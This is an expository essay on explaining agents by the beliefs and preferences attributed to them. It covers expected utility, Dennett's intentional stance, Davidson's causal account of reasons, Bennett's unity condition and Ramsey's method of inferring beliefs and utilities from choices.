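# Explaining agents by the beliefs and preferences attributed to them, and how much rationality this requires

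## Beliefs, preferences and the meanings of "rational"

A belief–desire explanation accounts for what an agent did by saying what it believed and wanted. For example, a woman leaves home with an umbrella because she believes it will rain and prefers to stay dry. People explain one another this way every day, and economists, biologists and philosophers of mind do much the same more carefully. Such explanations seem to depend on the agent being rational in some sense. If the woman had the same belief and preference but left her umbrella at home, they would not explain what she did. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much rationality is required. The most demanding answer is that the agent must choose the best option available given its beliefs and preferences. Weaker answers require a choice that is nearly the best, or only that choices vary in some regular way with the agent's beliefs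 and preferences.

The umbrella explanation cites one belief and one preference and leaves out a good deal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes that it will keep the water off, and only if she doesn't want to get wet. The explanation omits her evidence, which might be a forecast or a dark sky, and it omits how confident she is and how much she dislikes carrying things. Nor does it describe the process behind the choice. She may have weighed the matter at the door or picked up the umbrella without a thought, and the explanation could be true either way. (The vision scientist David Marr drew a similar line between what a system computes and the procedure by which it does so.)

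An attribution is a claim that an agent has a certain belief or preference, made to explain or predict what the agent does. A belief is the state of taking something to be true, and it needs no reflection. Most people believe they have heads without ever dwelling on it. A preference is a ranking of one option or outcome above another. Philosophers often speak of desires instead, but "preference" is useful here because it is comparative. The woman would also like to have her hands free, and what she does depends on how she ranks that against staying dry.

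### Expected utility

Beliefs also come in degrees. A number from 0 to 1, her degree of belief, can represent how confident the woman is of rain, and another number, a utility, can represent how strongly she prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by her degree of belief that it will occur if she takes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an umbrella case with these numbers:

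| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so it is the right choice under expected utility theory. With these utilities, taking it is the better option whenever her degree of belief in rain is above 0.5.

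Which option is best for her depends on more than the order in which she ranks the three outcomes. If the utilities are changed to 4 for being encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and unencumbered, the order stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. The utilities must therefore also represent how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, which affects her attitude to gambles. With the first set of utilities, she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of getting wet or staying dry and unencumbered, whereas with the second she prefers the gamble. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which option is best.

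Decision theorists mostly use utility to measure preference of any kind, selfish or not, so a parent who dies to save a child can be maximising expected utility. Expected utility theory can be used normatively, as an account of how people ought to choose. Classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose, or to predict their choices without any claim about what goes on in their heads. The theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, which counts against the descriptive and predictive uses but not against the normative one.

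### The three stances

The best-known account of explaining agents by their beliefs and desires comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered the ways a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move.

She could take the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the effects of her input through the circuits to the reply, but in practice there are too many variables. People mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a computer that doesn't respond because nobody has plugged it in. It is the only stance from which they can predict a malfunction.

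From the design stance, she would assume that each part does its job. If she knows the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. She can take the basic parts to be transistors and switches, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player is left with the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She asks which move would be most rational given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules of chess and its information, including any misinformation. If that information includes a record of her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, the computer's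 best move may differ from the one it would make against a stranger.

The intentional stance adds to the design stance the assumption that the design is optimal as well as in working order, and its predictions can fail for that reason. The program may have a flaw, the player may misjudge what information the program has, or she may be the weaker player and miss the move that the computer finds. The method is still useful when it cannot single out one move. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observed that a typical position allows a great many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, so a player who assumes rationality can ignore nearly all the legal moves.

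On this account, the choice of stance is practical. The same person can adopt the intentional stance while playing against the computer, the design stance while improving its program and the physical stance while repairing it. People also ordinarily use the intentional stance to predict what animals will do. They can tell which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing about maze experiments. Dennett also argues that attributing beliefs and preferences to an agent has no predictive power without some assumption of rationality.

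### Five meanings of "rational"

Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, describes rationality as one of the most central concepts in cognitive science and one of the least well defined. Dennett himself shifts between meanings. In 1971 he says that "rational" so far means only optimal design relative to goals and constraints, which is a matter of doing the best thing. In 1981 he starts from agents who believe all the implications of their beliefs and hold no contradictory pairs of them, which is a matter of logic, and revises downward from there. At least five requirements go by the name:

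- Consistency: the agent has no contradictory beliefs.
- Deductive closure: the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.
- Maximising expected utility: the agent always chooses an option whose expected utility is as high as any available.
- Near-optimal choice: the expected utility of what the agent chooses falls only a little short of the best available.
- Systematic dependence: the agent's choices change in a regular way with its beliefs and preferences, whether or not they are near-optimal.

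Consistency and closure are easily confused. Suppose the woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain and that rain will stop the cricket. If she also believes that the cricket will go ahead, her beliefs are inconsistent, though no two of them contradict each other. If she has not considered whether the cricket will go ahead, her beliefs are consistent but not closed. Closure is much harder to satisfy. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that no finite creature could satisfy it, because any belief has infinitely many consequences and most of them are too long to state in a lifetime.

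Cherniak also argued that closure demands more than maximising expected utility does, since it requires agents to draw even useless conclusions. This is right about agents, but the formal theory obscures the difference by representing beliefs as sets of possibilities. If q holds in every possibility where p holds, an agent who is certain of p is automatically certain of q. An actual person could always pick the best option without drawing conclusions that made no difference to her choice. But she would have to draw all those that did, and some are very hard to draw. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the best action depended on whether the conjecture followed from the axioms of arithmetic, maximising would require a proof that mathematicians have sought without success.

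Maximising is also undemanding because it does not require appropriate values or reasonable beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the normative theory a minimal account of rationality for this reason. A man who expects rain because of his horoscope maximises expected utility when he takes an umbrella. Dennett's strategy requires more. Its basic rule, in the 1981 version, is to attribute the beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its situation and purposes, and the horoscope reader has a belief he ought not to have. The phrase "rationality assumption" covers this wider idea that the agent believes and does what it ought to, given its evidence, beliefs and preferences.

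Near-optimal choice requires only that an option be close to the best. In the first umbrella case, leaving the umbrella at home yields 4, while the best option yields 5. Whether this shortfall of 1 is small depends on what it is compared with, since multiplying all the woman's utilities by 100 would raise it to 100 without changing anything about her. One could compare it with the difference in utility between her best and worst outcomes, which is 10. Near-optimality also differs from what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, because such an option can still be far worse than the best one.

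An agent can show systematic dependence without near-optimal choice, or near-optimal choice without systematic dependence. Suppose that a woman with the first set of utilities takes her umbrella only when her degree of belief in rain passes 0.9. At 0.8 she makes a poor choice by leaving it behind, which is worth 2 to her, when taking it would be worth 5. Her choices still follow her beliefs, and anyone who knew her rule could use those beliefs to explain why she carried an umbrella on Monday and left it at home on Tuesday. Her neighbour, who has the same utilities, carries an umbrella every day out of habit. They live in a wet town where his degree of belief in rain never drops below 0.45, so taking the umbrella is never worth more than 0.5 less to him than leaving it. His choices are always near-optimal, but his beliefs about rain do not explain them, since he would carry the umbrella whatever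 he believed.

Systematic dependence by itself is a weak requirement, however. A man who took his umbrella only when he was confident of sunshine would satisfy it while choosing the worse option almost every time. Cherniak's own condition rules him out. It requires an agent to attempt some, though not necessarily all, of the actions that it believes would tend to satisfy its desires. The agent must also refrain from enough unsuitable actions, because a creature that behaved at random would eventually do something to fit any beliefs an observer attributed to it.

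### Interpretationism and representationalism

None of this settles whether the chess computer has beliefs, a question Dennett set aside in 1971. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Their predictions are the same whether they call what they ascribe beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers* he went further and claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that can be explained or predicted well by attributing them. The philosopher Donald Davidson was its other leading defender. Someone can use the strategy without accepting interpretationism, much as a doctor can diagnose a virus from its symptoms without supposing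 that the virus consists in them.

One worry about interpretationism is that it counts too many things as believers. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern he was speaking from. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that the attribution adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report the philosopher William Child's distinction between the view that being interpretable as a believer is what makes something a believer and the more cautious view that the two always go together.

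The main rival is representationalism, the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right causal role. For the woman to believe that it will rain, something in her head must represent rain and be ready for use when she reasons and decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this picture. Jerry Fodor, one of its main advocates, required that beliefs and desires can be evaluated for truth or satisfaction, that they have causal powers, and that the generalisations of common-sense psychology are largely true of them. The last condition still requires a good deal of regularity, since those generalisations include that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

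The two views often lead to the same conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss software characters that Park and colleagues built around a language model in 2023. Each character keeps a written record of its observations and goals. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the others. An interpretationist can attribute this goal to the character because its conversations would be hard to explain without the goal, and a representationalist can do so because the stored sentences produced those conversations.

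Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about Rudolfo, an alien in an example from the encyclopedia entry. He arrives in a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours, but nobody knows what is inside his head. For an interpretationist, his behaviour is enough to show that he believes tax returns are due in April, while a representationalist must allow that he may have no beliefs. Interpretationists can still accept that people have inner representations. Dennett expected some version of the hypothesis that brains store sentence-like representations to prove correct, but he regarded it as a separate empirical claim, and thought people would still have beliefs if it turned out to be false.

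The dispute matters most when people fail to be rational. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving herself, the intentional strategy gives no stable answer about what she believes. A strong realist would say that she still has particular beliefs, which we cannot detect using the strategy. Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs she has.

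## How an attribution answers a why-question

People usually attribute beliefs and preferences to answer a why-question, and the right answer depends on what the asker wants to know. Suppose a woman walks to the shop. Someone who asks why might want to know why she walked rather than drove, or why she walked to the shop rather than to the park. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that every why-question involves a set of alternatives, which he called its contrast class. Speakers rarely state the alternatives and instead rely on stress or context to convey them ("why did she *walk* to the shop?").

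Different beliefs and preferences answer the two questions. She walked rather than drove because she believed the car park would be full, and she preferred walking to queuing for a space. She went to the shop rather than the park because she believed the shop had milk, and she preferred having milk for breakfast to spending an afternoon in the park. Mentioning the milk wouldn't explain why she didn't drive, since she could have brought it home in the car.

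Expected utility can be used to make the same point. Suppose that walking to the shop is worth 6 to her, driving and parking right away is worth 8, and driving to a full car park is worth 2. If p is her degree of belief that the car park is full, driving has an expected utility of 8(1 − p) + 2p, or 8 − 6p, which is less than the 6 for walking whenever p is above one third. Having the milk adds the same amount to walking and to driving, so it doesn't affect that comparison, but it does affect the comparison between going to the shop and going to the park, where there is no milk.

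A contrast also limits how much an explanation has to show. Perhaps a free bus would have suited her better than walking or driving, and she knew about it but didn't think of it that morning. Her belief about the car park still explains why she walked rather than drove, even though walking wasn't her best option.

### Making sense of an action and predicting it

Philosophers of history argued in the 1950s and 1960s about what such an explanation achieves. William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), held that it shows that the action was the thing to do, given the agent's reasons. To explain why a general retreated, a historian reconstructs the calculation from the general's own beliefs, including the false ones, until the retreat makes sense. Later philosophers, including Till Grüne-Yanoff, require this kind of explanation to make the action intelligible.

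Carl Hempel had argued since the 1940s that historians, like scientists, explain an event by showing that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and some general laws. He objected that Dray's explanations give us grounds for thinking that the action was appropriate but none for thinking that it would happen, because people often fail to do what is appropriate. Hempel proposed to fill the gap with a premise about the agent. Applied to the woman, his version runs:

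- She was in a situation of a certain kind (she needed milk, believed the car park was full, and so on).
- She was a rational agent at the time.
- In a situation of that kind, a rational agent will walk.
- Therefore, she walked.

For Hempel, the second premise was an empirical claim about how she is disposed to behave, and it could turn out to be false.

An action can be predictable without being sensible given the agent's beliefs and preferences, or the reverse. A man who is terrified of lifts climbs twelve floors every morning, although he believes the lift is perfectly safe and hates the climb. His colleagues can predict that he will take the stairs, but doing so isn't sensible given what he believes and wants. Another man has put off seeing a dentist about an aching tooth for three years and finally goes. His reasons make the visit sensible, but they had done so all along, and nobody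 who knew him expected him to go.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose the woman had two reasons to walk. The car park was full, and her doctor had told her to take more exercise, which she agreed was good advice. She walked because the car park was full. The advice had not led her to walk instead of driving once in the past six months, and it did not influence her that morning either. Either reason alone would have made walking sensible, and an observer who knew only about the advice and thought her sensible would have expected her to walk, but it would be false to say that she walked because of the advice.

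Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) made this the central difficulty for accounts of how reasons explain. A person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason, so an explanation must cite a belief and a desire that would justify what she did and also say that she did it *because* of them. Davidson argued that this is the ordinary "because" of cause and effect. The woman's belief about the car park and her dislike of queuing caused her to walk, and her doctor's advice did not.

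Many philosophers at the time thought this impossible. Davidson (2001) recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events* that a main argument was that causal claims rest on laws, which people learn by induction, whereas we usually know why someone acted without knowing any serious laws about it. Davidson agreed that explanations by reasons don't involve laws but denied that this stops them from being causal, because a law may connect two events only under some descriptions of them. In his 1963 example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event on page 5 therefore caused the event on page 13, although nobody would look for a law about page numbers. Likewise, "she believed the car park was full" may pick out a cause of her walking without describing it in terms that appear in any law. Davidson later counted Hempel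 as an early supporter of the causal view but disagreed with him about the role of laws. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant again, to the point where people often treat it as obvious.

His argument is an inference to the best explanation. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that it depends on the contrast between acting on one reason and acting on another, and that a causal theorist can explain this contrast only by adding that some reasons are motivationally stronger than others. But someone who denies that reasons are causes can also say that the car park weighed more with her than the doctor did. If so, the two-reason example doesn't settle whether reasons are causes until one side has a better account of motivational strength.

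It is also not enough for the belief and desire to cause the movement. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They would have justified letting go from his point of view, but he didn't let go for that reason. The belief and desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson did not think he could say in general what the right way is.

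### What she would have done otherwise

If the woman walked because she believed the car park was full, we can usually infer what she might have done with a different belief. She put the chance of a full car park at 0.7, so driving was worth 3.8 to her, while walking was worth 6. Had she put the chance at 0.2, driving would have been worth 6.8, and she would have driven. This counterfactual is part of what makes the attribution useful, since a neighbour who wants a lift can infer from it that changing her belief about the car park could get her to drive.

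Counterfactuals of this kind can be true even if she chooses badly. If she drove only when p was below 0.1, her belief would still make a difference to what she did, even though she would often make the wrong choice, like the woman who took her umbrella only when her degree of belief in rain passed 0.9.

There are exceptions. Perhaps, if she had expected to find a space, she would have remembered the doctor's advice and walked anyway. She still walked because she didn't expect to find one. So the fact that someone would have acted differently with a different belief is good evidence that they acted on a reason, but it is not the same thing as acting on one.

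A further puzzle is how a belief can make a difference when events in her brain were enough to move her legs. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered this in the 1990s with what they called program explanation. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules break the glass by hitting it, and the temperature's role is to make it practically certain that some molecules will hit hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the cracking. An explanation that mentions only the molecules gives more detail about what happened, but it omits the fact that the flask would have cracked even if those molecules had missed.

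On this view, the woman's belief is like the temperature. Particular neural events produced her walking, and her having the belief ensured that some events of a suitable kind would do so. If she had heard about the car park on the radio instead of from a neighbour, the neural events would have been different, but she would still have walked. A complete list of the neural events that did occur would leave this out. The belief explains her action without being an additional cause alongside those events.

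### The unity condition

That answer raises the question of when beliefs add anything. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. A thermostat has this structure, at least superficially. It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. A vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block lacks even this structure. It gives a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and Block called the second state a simple analogue of a desire for a nickel. But the machine never does anything because it "thinks" it will get a nickel that way.

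Bennett nevertheless denies that the thermostat has beliefs and desires. We could say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second description covers all the same behaviour, and we can explain why it is true by describing one mechanism, without mentioning goals. Bennett holds that an intentional account is false when a single mechanical account matches it like this.

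He generalises this into the unity condition. A system genuinely has beliefs and desires only if some class of its behaviour falls under a single account of the form "it did this because it thought this was the way to get G", and under no single mechanistic generalisation. A generalisation is mechanistic if it links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, or to a range of movements that differ only in a few settings, such as direction. For example, when a chameleon flicks out its tongue at a fly, we might say that it wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. If the fly's distance and position turn out to control the tongue through one simple mechanism, most people will feel that there was less to the behaviour than they had thought.

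By contrast, an animal that hunts rabbits responds to various sights, sounds and smells, and it runs, digs, swims, climbs or keeps still. Its inputs have nothing in common as sensations and belong together only because each is evidence that some movement will get it food. The movements belong together only because each is likely to succeed. Describing the animal as wanting food and doing what it thinks will provide it groups these episodes in a way that no physiological account would. It also lets us predict, as we otherwise could not, that the animal will go after a particular rabbit *somehow*. The woman's trips to the shop satisfy the condition even more easily, because she might learn about the car park from a sign, a phone call or the length of the queue, and respond by walking, cycling or waiting until evening.

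The condition is a matter of degree, with thousands of mechanisms at one end and a single one at the other. Davidson took it to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, whether or not anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still have thoughts about them. Bennett answered that the creature meets the condition if many different clues trigger the one movement, but that if only one kind of clue does, there is no strong intuition that it is thinking.

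Bennett uses the same reasoning to choose between attributions. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want the others to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. We are entitled to the first reading only if the occasions when it calls share nothing simpler. If the monkey also called when the others were already in the trees, that would count against the second reading. Even then, it might just want them to be in a tree, whether by climbing one or staying put, which still involves no thought about their beliefs. Bennett doubts that anyone will ever be entitled to say that a non-human animal has tried to make another believe something.

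Unity isn't enough to make an attribution explanatory, because the pattern might be a coincidence. Bennett imagines that Joe hates about forty of the cities he knows, each for its own reason, and that these happen to be exactly the ones governed by a ward system. So Joe hates every ward-system city he knows, but this doesn't explain why he hates Detroit, one of the forty, or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. An animal could in principle have many food-getting mechanisms through the same sort of coincidence. A history that connects the mechanisms to their result rules this out. Evolution may have preserved them because they got food, or the animal may learn from experience which methods work. In either case, seeing the animal hunt in some ways gives us grounds to expect it to hunt in others.

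### Which explanations people find satisfying

Psychologists have tested what people look for in explanations of behaviour. In *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni suggest that people prefer explanations that are simple and have what they call rational support, meaning that the behaviour makes sense for a rational agent with the beliefs and preferences in question. Their example is a driver who is speeding recklessly down a road. She might be late for a meeting, not know the speed limit, or have a broken speedometer. Each of these seems a better explanation than all three combined, and any of them seems better than saying that she was speeding because she knew George Washington was the first US president.

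They did not test the driver example. In their first experiment, 105 people saw a row of seats in which Alice, Bob and Carol were already sitting, and learned which seat Lori took when she arrived. Participants rated 13 explanations from 1 to 7, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" and "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Bob". Each person saw one of three seating arrangements. In a replication, each person saw all three. Its analysis covered 85 people, after excluding 41 who had failed an attention check, and including them did not change the conclusions.

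Jern and colleagues measured rational support by the probability that someone with the stated preferences would take Lori's seat. Their model makes the probability of choosing each seat proportional to its expected utility, so people are more likely to choose better seats but don't always choose the best one. They counted an explanation as simpler if it required Lori to care about fewer people's positions. They expected people to combine the two measures as Bayesian reasoners would, giving simpler explanations a higher prior probability and treating rational support as the evidence.

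A third experiment, with 100 people, varied beliefs instead of preferences. Someone who either liked or disliked clowns chose one of five seating sections in front of three stages, and the explanations differed in where he believed the clown, the magician and the acrobat would perform. The table gives the correlation between the average ratings and each of four models.

| Model | Seats, first study | Seats, replication | Likes clowns | Dislikes clowns |
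|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity only | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rational support only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Both, combined as probabilities | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Both, multiplied without converting to probabilities | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Rational support matters throughout, but the evidence for simplicity is weaker. When Lori sat next to Alice, people in the first study rated the explanation "near Alice" one point higher than "near Alice and far from Bob and Carol", and people in the replication rated it 0.64 points higher. A statistical analysis better suited to rating scales did not confirm this difference in either study, though in the replication it strongly confirmed a preference for the simpler explanation in another pair. Simplicity had no detectable effect on ratings of explanations that cite beliefs. Jern and colleagues suggest that people who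 read that a character believed the clown would be on stage A fill in what he must have believed about the other stages, which makes all the explanations about equally complex.

People gave high ratings to "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and near Bob" when several seats would have served that purpose almost equally well. The explanation makes her seat a sensible choice, but it gives little reason to expect that seat rather than its neighbour. Jern and colleagues interpret the ratings as showing that people asked whether the choice achieved her aim and disregarded how well the other seats would have done so. If so, people were applying a standard closer to Dray's than to Hempel's.

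Contrast may explain an older finding that seemed to count against simplicity. In a 1984 study, Leddo, Abelson and Gross asked people why John chose Dartmouth. People thought it more probable that he wanted a prestigious college and Dartmouth offered a good course in his subject than that he wanted a prestigious college. Jern and colleagues point out that wanting a prestigious college is not sufficient on its own for choosing Dartmouth over other colleges. When the question was why John did not stop at an Italian restaurant, people found "he was not hungry" just as good an explanation as "he was not hungry and does not like Italian food".

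These experiments can't show that people insist on rational explanations, since almost all the explanations offered described preferences or beliefs that might have given someone a reason. In a study by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), people read about a woman who screamed at her boss and hit him when he approached her about a project. They found it more satisfying to be told that she had a named condition, such as "Depathy", than that she had an unnamed condition or a general tendency to behave like that. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for this. The preference for a name also suggests that what people find satisfying may differ from what is true.

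### The charge of emptiness

Observers often have little evidence about an agent beyond its choices. If they see the woman walk, conclude that she prefers walking to driving, and then explain her walk by this preference, they seem to have described the same fact twice.

We can legitimately explain an observation by something we inferred from it. Even if footprints in the snow are our only evidence that someone crossed the garden, the crossing still explains the footprints. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. But the person who left the footprints is distinct from them, and it is less clear that a preference is distinct from the choices from which we infer it. On a reading still common in economics, a preference for walking over driving is just the fact that someone chooses walking when both are available, or would if they were. Most philosophers of decision theory reject this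 behavioural reading because they want preferences to explain choices. They defend a mentalistic reading, on which a preference is a state of mind. For Daniel Hausman, it is a judgement that one option is better than another, taking everything relevant into account. For Franz Dietrich and Christian List, it is whatever state plays the role of desire in explaining what people do.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists, even though she too wants to explain choices by states of mind. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, before an important meeting. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep her nerves down for the meeting. If he modelled this in decision theory with just two outcomes, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she would have to prefer each to the other. Treating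 her as indifferent would not solve the problem, because she would have made the same choices even if the drink she chose had been slightly harder to find. For the model to be consistent, the outcomes must be something like "drinks tea, which has less caffeine, on the day of an important meeting", with further details about the quality of the tea, how much milk is left and whether she is late.

Thoma argues that preferences between such detailed outcomes explain very little, even if they are states of mind. Suppose a child swaps one card showing a mythical creature for another and, asked why, says "because I preferred it". We have learned almost nothing. Listing every feature of both cards wouldn't help, because we still wouldn't know which features she liked and which she put up with. A more general attitude, such as a wish to complete a set, would tell us more. The flatmate's explanation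 works because it cites such attitudes, a taste for coffee and a dislike of being nervous at meetings, which also help to explain her choices on other days. The detailed preferences in a decision-theoretic model can help him infer these attitudes, but he can also infer them from a record of her choices.

A mentalist might reply that an agent's actual preferences are a safer guide to her general attitudes than her choices are. Thoma answers that if the agent acts against her preferences, they do not explain what she did, and if she acts in accordance with them, her choices are just as good a guide. Thoma adds that the mentalistic reading excludes too many agents. On a sleepy morning, an agent may make coffee thinking only of coffee, without ever forming a view about drinking coffee on a day with no meeting when she isn't late. She still acts intentionally and for a reason. Even some rats and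 pigeons choose consistently enough for decision theory to apply. A mentalist could say that the agent weighed the alternatives unconsciously. But the weighing could have produced the choice directly, so Thoma sees no gain in supposing that it first produced a detailed preference.

Thoma's dilemma is less convincing when we want to explain more than one choice. If her finger slips on a vending machine and she gets tea, her preference for coffee doesn't explain that cup, but it may explain the fifty times she got coffee. A mentalist can call the tea a mistake. On the behavioural reading, we have to record a preference for tea or find some ground for leaving the episode out. Thoma also concedes that the model has to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, or a change of belief will look like an inconsistency. She thinks this is compatible with the idea that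 preference is choice.

On her view, the charge of emptiness is largely correct about the preferences in economic models, which summarise choices. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared such a summary to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone. But she thinks the charge is wrong about the general attitudes that people cite in ordinary life, because these have consequences beyond the choices that led us to attribute them. The woman may have walked because the car park was full or because she enjoys the fresh air. If the full car park was the reason, we would expect her to drive on Sundays, when it is empty. Bennett likewise counts an attribution as explanatory only if it could have supported a prediction.

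An observer can make an attribution empty by protecting it from failure. If she walks on Sunday, he might say that she prefers driving except on Sundays, and add another exception whenever she surprises him. The kind of detail that makes Thoma's breakfasts consistent could make any behaviour consistent. If every outcome includes the date, nobody ever faces the same choice twice, and no series of choices can be inconsistent. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. An important meeting then makes two cups of tea different outcomes, but the date alone doesn't. This gives the theory content by assuming something about which preferences are reasonable. Observers could avoid that assumption by fixing the list of relevant details before they look at the choices, but their model may then fail.

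### What these accounts require of the agent

Dray's account requires the most rationality. If "the thing to do" means the best option from the agent's own point of view, the account can explain only optimal choices, and a historian who uses it needs another kind of explanation for the man who takes the stairs. Hempel's schema mentions rationality, but any reliable disposition would work in its place. If we replaced "she was a rational agent" with "he avoids lifts whatever he thinks of them" and adjusted the generalisation to match, the conclusion would still follow.

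On the causal account, an agent can act for a reason while believing that she has a better reason to do something else. Davidson holds that the reason with the strongest causal influence need not be the one she considers best. Program explanation requires that her beliefs and preferences make suitable behaviour likely across many variations in the underlying events, and this could be true of someone who regularly chooses the second-best option. Thoma's behavioural reading requires choices to be consistent, in that nobody strictly prefers an option to itself and preferences are transitive, but it doesn't require the options to be worth having.

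Bennett requires only that an agent responds to evidence that it can do something to get what it wants, and then does it. The agent doesn't have to find the best means or balance one goal against another. The requirement still excludes the man who took his umbrella only when he was confident of sunshine, since he didn't do what he thought would keep him dry.

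## Working out beliefs and preferences together from choices

Observers often have to infer both an agent's beliefs and her preferences from her choices, and a single choice settles neither. Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella at home, and the trouble of carrying it would have lowered her utility by 1. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.1 and getting wet would lower her utility by 5, she expects to lose 0.5 by going without it. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.9 but hardly minds getting wet, a loss of 1, she expects to lose 0.9. Leaving the umbrella is the better choice in both cases, as it is whenever the probability she gives to rain, multiplied by the loss from getting wet, is less than 1.

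A woman who counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1 leaves it at home. An observer who knew that she counted getting wet as a loss of 5 could infer that her degree of belief in rain was below 0.2, and one who knew her degree of belief could infer an upper limit on the loss from getting wet. But the observer needs to know one to infer the other. Watching her on more days may not help. If she takes the umbrella when the sky turns black, her degree of belief may have risen from 0.1 to 0.4, with getting wet a loss of 5, or from 0.2 to 0.8, with getting wet a loss of 2.5.

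### Ramsey's method

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out an agent's beliefs and preferences together from her choices. He began with an event that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not, which an observer can identify without knowing any utilities. He used that event to measure her utilities, then used the utilities to measure her other degrees of belief.

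Suppose a woman prefers wine to water, and we offer her a choice between "wine if the coin lands heads, water if tails" and "water if heads, wine if tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first bet, and if she thought tails more likely, she would prefer the second. If she is indifferent, her degree of belief in heads is 0.5. Where p is that degree of belief and w and v are the utilities of wine and water, indifference means that pw + (1 − p)v = pv + (1 − p)w. This simplifies to (2p − 1)(w − v) = 0, and since w and v differ, p must be 0.5, however strongly she prefers wine.

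The test assumes that she doesn't care how the coin lands except for what she wins. Ramsey called a proposition of this kind ethically neutral. If wine won on heads pleased her more than wine won on tails, she might prefer the first bet even though she thought the coin fair. When Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried a version of the method on people in the 1950s, they used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, so that nobody would have a favourite side. Philosophers have often questioned the notion of ethical neutrality, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* develops a version of the method that doesn't use it.

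We can now use the coin to measure the woman's utilities. We set wine at 1 and water at 0, since the zero point and unit are arbitrary. If she is indifferent between a beer and a coin-flip for wine or water, the utility of beer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. If she is indifferent between cider and a coin-flip for wine or beer, the utility of cider is 0.75. We can divide the scale as finely as we like if there are enough drinks.

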